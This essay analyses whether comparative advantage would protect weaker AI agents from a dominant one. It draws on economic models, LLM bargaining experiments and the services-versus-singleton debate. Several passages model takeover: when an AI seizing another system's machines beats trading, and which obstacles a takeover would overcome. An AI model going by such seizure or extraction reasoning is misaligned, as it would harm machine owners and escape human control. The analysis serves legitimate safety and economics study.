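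A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI*, an online discussion, thinks the usual barrier to trade is difficulty coordinating rather than a difference in power. For example, people couldn't make a deal with mosquitoes even if they wanted to. Coordination should be easier between two AI systems, which can at least exchange offers.

Software that divides work among agents may also miss trades like this one. *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?* (2026) describes a protocol called Agora, in which agents pass on parts of a visual task that they are unsure about. Agent *i* passes work to agent *j* when

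*c*ᵢ > *c*ⱼ(1 − *ξ*ⱼ)

where *c* is an agent's cost and *ξ* its expertise. This rule compares absolute costs. A report takes the dominant system 6 minutes and the outside system 15, so if cost means time and neither has special expertise, the dominant system will write every report itself. It would trade only if its cost included the proofs it gives up.

### The hardware objection

The example assumes that only the outside system can run on its chips. But the dominant system could run on them too, and they would then produce 10 reports an hour instead of 4. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that doubling the computing power used to run a model can double its output, because the extra power can run more copies. Ricardo's argument assumed that workers and capital stay in their own country, which fails for a program that can move to any suitable machine.

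Even on the most favorable terms the outside system would accept, the dominant system gains only 3 proofs an hour from trade. The hardware would give it 10, so it should prefer the hardware whenever acquiring it would reduce that gain by less than 7 proofs an hour.

The dominant system may not need force to get the machines. At the highest price for reports, the outside system earns its owner 4 proofs an hour. If the dominant system offers 5 proofs an hour to rent the machines, the owner should accept, and the dominant system keeps the other 5 that the machines produce. Both companies gain, but the outside system stops running. So even when trade works as the theory predicts, it protects the owner of the machines but not the software running on them.

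New hardware could also lead the dominant system to replace the outside one. If the dominant system can rent extra machines for 2 proofs an hour, it can write each report for 0.2 proofs, less than the 0.25 that the outside system needs. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* cites a similar result by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which human workers' pay falls to the cost of doing the same work with computers.

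Comparative advantage offers even less protection if the dominant system can take what it wants. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo compared trading with being left alone, so the theory applies only to parties who can refuse to trade, which horses never could. According to one reader, the US horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI system will trade with a party that is already protected, but that the prospect of trade does not itself provide protection.

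The example shows how much protection matters. At half a proof per report, trading is worth 2 proofs an hour to the dominant system, and seizing the machines is worth 10. If a failed attempt would lose it only the trade, seizure is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 20%. If failure would also bring a penalty equivalent to losing 30 proofs an hour, the chance has to be above 80%.

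In the economic model of *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI system can take everything from weaker agents, but it must first spend resources on power, and each further increase in power takes at least as many resources as the last. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds taxing as an alternative to trading and stealing. Heavy theft leaves people with little reason to keep producing, so a far-sighted AI system takes less and leaves them working. In the model it still earns more from taxing them than from trading with them.

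Taxing an outside system makes sense only if that system has something the dominant system can't run better itself. In the example, a tax could bring in at most 4 reports an hour, while the seized machines could produce 10.

The hardware objection's most doubtful assumption is that a more capable system produces more per chip. Leading models are often expensive to run. On the same machines, a small model built for customs work might write 40 simple reports while the dominant system writes 10, in which case replacing the small model would be wasteful. The dominant system could train its own small model, but that also costs money.

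### What could stop a takeover

Suppose the freight planner is now the dominant system and would like to replace the port's agent. Six things could get in its way:

| Obstacle | How it protects the port's agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The port authority can refuse to sell or rent out its machines | The planner's owner offers more than the agent earns |
| Law | Courts punish theft, and regulators can block a purchase | The planner can ignore the courts, or the purchase is too small to interest regulators |
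| Price | Other buyers bid for the same chips | Chips become cheap, or the planner's owner outbids everyone |
| Switching cost | The port would have to retest every system connected to its agent | The planner can do that work cheaply |
| Private data | Only the port has live crane positions | The port sells the data separately, or the planner's owner installs cameras |
| Physical position | Ships unload where the berths and cranes are | Ships can use another port |

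The port's private data and physical position make it valuable, but they add less to the value of its AI agent. The planner could pay the port authority for a live feed of crane positions, learn to forecast from it, and stop using the port's agent. It would then have absorbed the agent's skill and replaced the agent, while still trading with the port for data and berths. An outside system with no private data or physical position, such as an agent for one of fifty customs brokers, has less to bargain with.

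Limited supplies of hardware can give a dominant system a reason to trade with other systems or to take over their machines. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses building times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres and 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories. During that wait, a dominant system that needs more computing power has to use somebody else's machines or pay others to do the work.

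### When buying is cheaper than building

Companies face the same choice whenever they consider making something they now buy. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if people could buy every task on the market. He answered that using a market costs money, because buyers have to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate contracts. A company does a task itself when organizing the work costs less than using the market.

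For *n* forecasts, the planner should keep buying if

*n*(*p* + *t*) < *F* + *n*(*m* + *q*)

where *p* is the price of a forecast, *t* the cost of arranging and checking it, *F* the one-off cost of building a replacement, *m* the cost of running it, and *q* the extra losses caused by its mistakes. Say a forecast costs $5 and checking it costs $1. A replacement costs $500,000 to build and $1 a forecast to run. If it is just as accurate, building pays after 100,000 forecasts. If the lack of live crane data adds $3 a forecast in idle trucks, the figure rises to 250,000, and at $5 building never pays.

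AI progress makes both buying and building cheaper. Shared protocols lower the cost of connecting to a supplier, and a system that can write software and train models quickly has a lower *F*. Checking answers from a black box stays expensive whatever the protocol, so buying probably won't become almost free. Neither option is likely to be the better choice in every case. A planner that needs one country's customs rules twice a year has little reason to build a model for them, while one that needs a million forecasts a year from the same port has good reason to build its own.

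Oliver Williamson, another economist, added that a supplier can exploit a customer who has invested in the relationship. Suppose the planner's owner spends $50,000 fitting its truck software to the port's forecasts and buys 25,000 of them a year. Switching to another forecaster would cost another $50,000, so the port could raise its price by almost $2 per forecast for a year without losing the customer. Williamson expected companies to bring work in-house when they depend on such investments, buy often and can't foresee every dispute in a contract. A company that builds on someone else's model also risks losing its supplier, as Windsurf did when it suddenly lost access to Claude.

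A small company that built its agent solely for the dominant system would also be at risk, because it would have no other buyer if that customer cut the price it paid. The company might sensibly refuse to specialize, and trade would then produce smaller gains.

In Coase's account, companies stop growing because managers find it harder to run each additional activity well. AI could weaken that limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and could all report directly to one coordinator. The paper gives these as reasons to expect powerful groups of agents, but the same advantages would let a single owner bring far more work in-house. The limit hasn't disappeared, though. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, larger teams of agents spent a larger share of their effort on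 coordination.

### Who gains when unequal agents bargain

If the two systems do trade, they still have to agree on how many proofs to exchange for each report. At 0.25 proofs per report, the dominant system gets the whole gain of 3 proofs, and at 1 proof per report, the outside system does. Comparative advantage doesn't determine where in that range they will settle.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal, and the researchers varied the buyer's budget. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones on 39 negotiations that every pair had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount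 of 6.1%.

| Weaker model | Discount when buying from DeepSeek-R1 | Discount when selling to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Weaker buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average. Zhu and colleagues describe the 9.5% as lost profit, but it is a difference in sale price, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. A seller who pays $80 for something and sells it for $90.50 instead of $100 loses nearly half the profit.

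Some weak agents also accepted deals that they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and sold below wholesale cost in 7.9% of cases as a seller. The claim that both sides gain from trade depends on each being able to recognize a bad offer. These models are old now, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them with a budget of $100 each. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in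 which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so the weaker side couldn't close the gap with better instructions.

The people with Haiku did worse but mostly failed to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant perfectly balanced, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have preferred Opus about 17% of the time. A dominant system could therefore take more than its share for a long time before the other side complained, at least in small deals among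 colleagues.

Speed can matter as much as skill in bargaining. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market of up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with the right dishes and outdoor seating at a low price. With a perfect search tool, the best models came close to the ideal result. But every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones.

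When Bansal and colleagues showed the agents 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A dominant seller with plenty of computing power could presumably answer first and win business with a mediocre offer, though the experiment didn't set strong agents against weak ones.

A stronger bargainer may also reduce the total gain to get a larger share. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) calls this an extractive counteroffer. Suppose a full exchange of data would give the planner and the port 6 each. The planner could instead propose a smaller exchange that gives the planner 8 and the port 1. The total falls from 12 to 9, but the port may still accept because it would get nothing if it refused.

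In all of these experiments, the weaker side could refuse a deal and keep what it had. The results are evidence about how unequal agents divide the gains from trade, but they do not show whether a far stronger system would choose to trade at all.

### Many services or one controller

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, expected advanced AI to consist of many specialized services. He argued that together these could do everything a single general agent could, because one of the services would develop new ones. Packing every skill into one agent would hide the complexity without removing it. Separate systems could also check one another's work.

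Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concedes that a single language model can have very broad abilities, which undercuts this argument's claim about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)". Drexler still expects specialization, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks to make them cheaper and more reliable. Drexler also acknowledged in the original report that advanced services would make it easier to build a powerful general agent, and that somebody would probably build one unless others actively prevented it.

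Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. They argue that the best model costs too much for most tasks, so customers will keep buying cheaper specialists. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) similarly suggests that less capable agents may be enough for most everyday uses where extra ability brings little benefit.

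A patchwork might arrive gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and people might not recognize it right away. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to trade inside controlled markets, with verified owners, deposits that agents lose if they misbehave, and automatic brakes on surges of activity. They also propose taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power. They think rules for how agents deal with each other might be easier to enforce than rules for what happens inside a single mind.

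The best reply to both Drexler and Tomašev and colleagues is that one company could own and run all the specialist services, which would make the checks between them much less independent. Separately owned services can work together only as long as agents can find each other, connect through common protocols and get permission to use what they find. If companies with the most useful systems refuse outside agents, as Amazon has tried to do with shopping agents, large parts of the network will be closed to them.

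Bostrom's expectation of a singleton depends on nearly the opposite conditions. A single controller must be able to get what it needs from the others while keeping them from catching up. Sytsma's model of two competing economies describes when the second condition might hold. In the model, a lead shrinks if the follower can imitate and invest fast enough, but grows if wide use of AI produces data that improves the technology or profits that pay for more hardware. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, the effects of wide use alone made the leader dominant, even though its AI was only about as productive as people and couldn't improve itself. But the model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and Sytsma chose wide ranges for unknown values, so the results show possible routes to dominance but not how likely they are.

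The strongest reply to the single-controller view is that a leader has trouble keeping its lead while profiting from it. Rivals can learn from any model it sells access to, but it earns nothing from customers on a model it keeps private. A leader could avoid this problem by earning enough from its own use of the model, for example in drug design or trading, or by becoming good enough at hiding the model's reasoning and blocking imitators.

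Both pictures could also come true at once. A single orchestrator might direct thousands of separately owned agents without reading or changing any of their weights. If those agents had no other way to reach customers, the orchestrator could decide which of them got work and on what terms, and it would have little reason to buy them.
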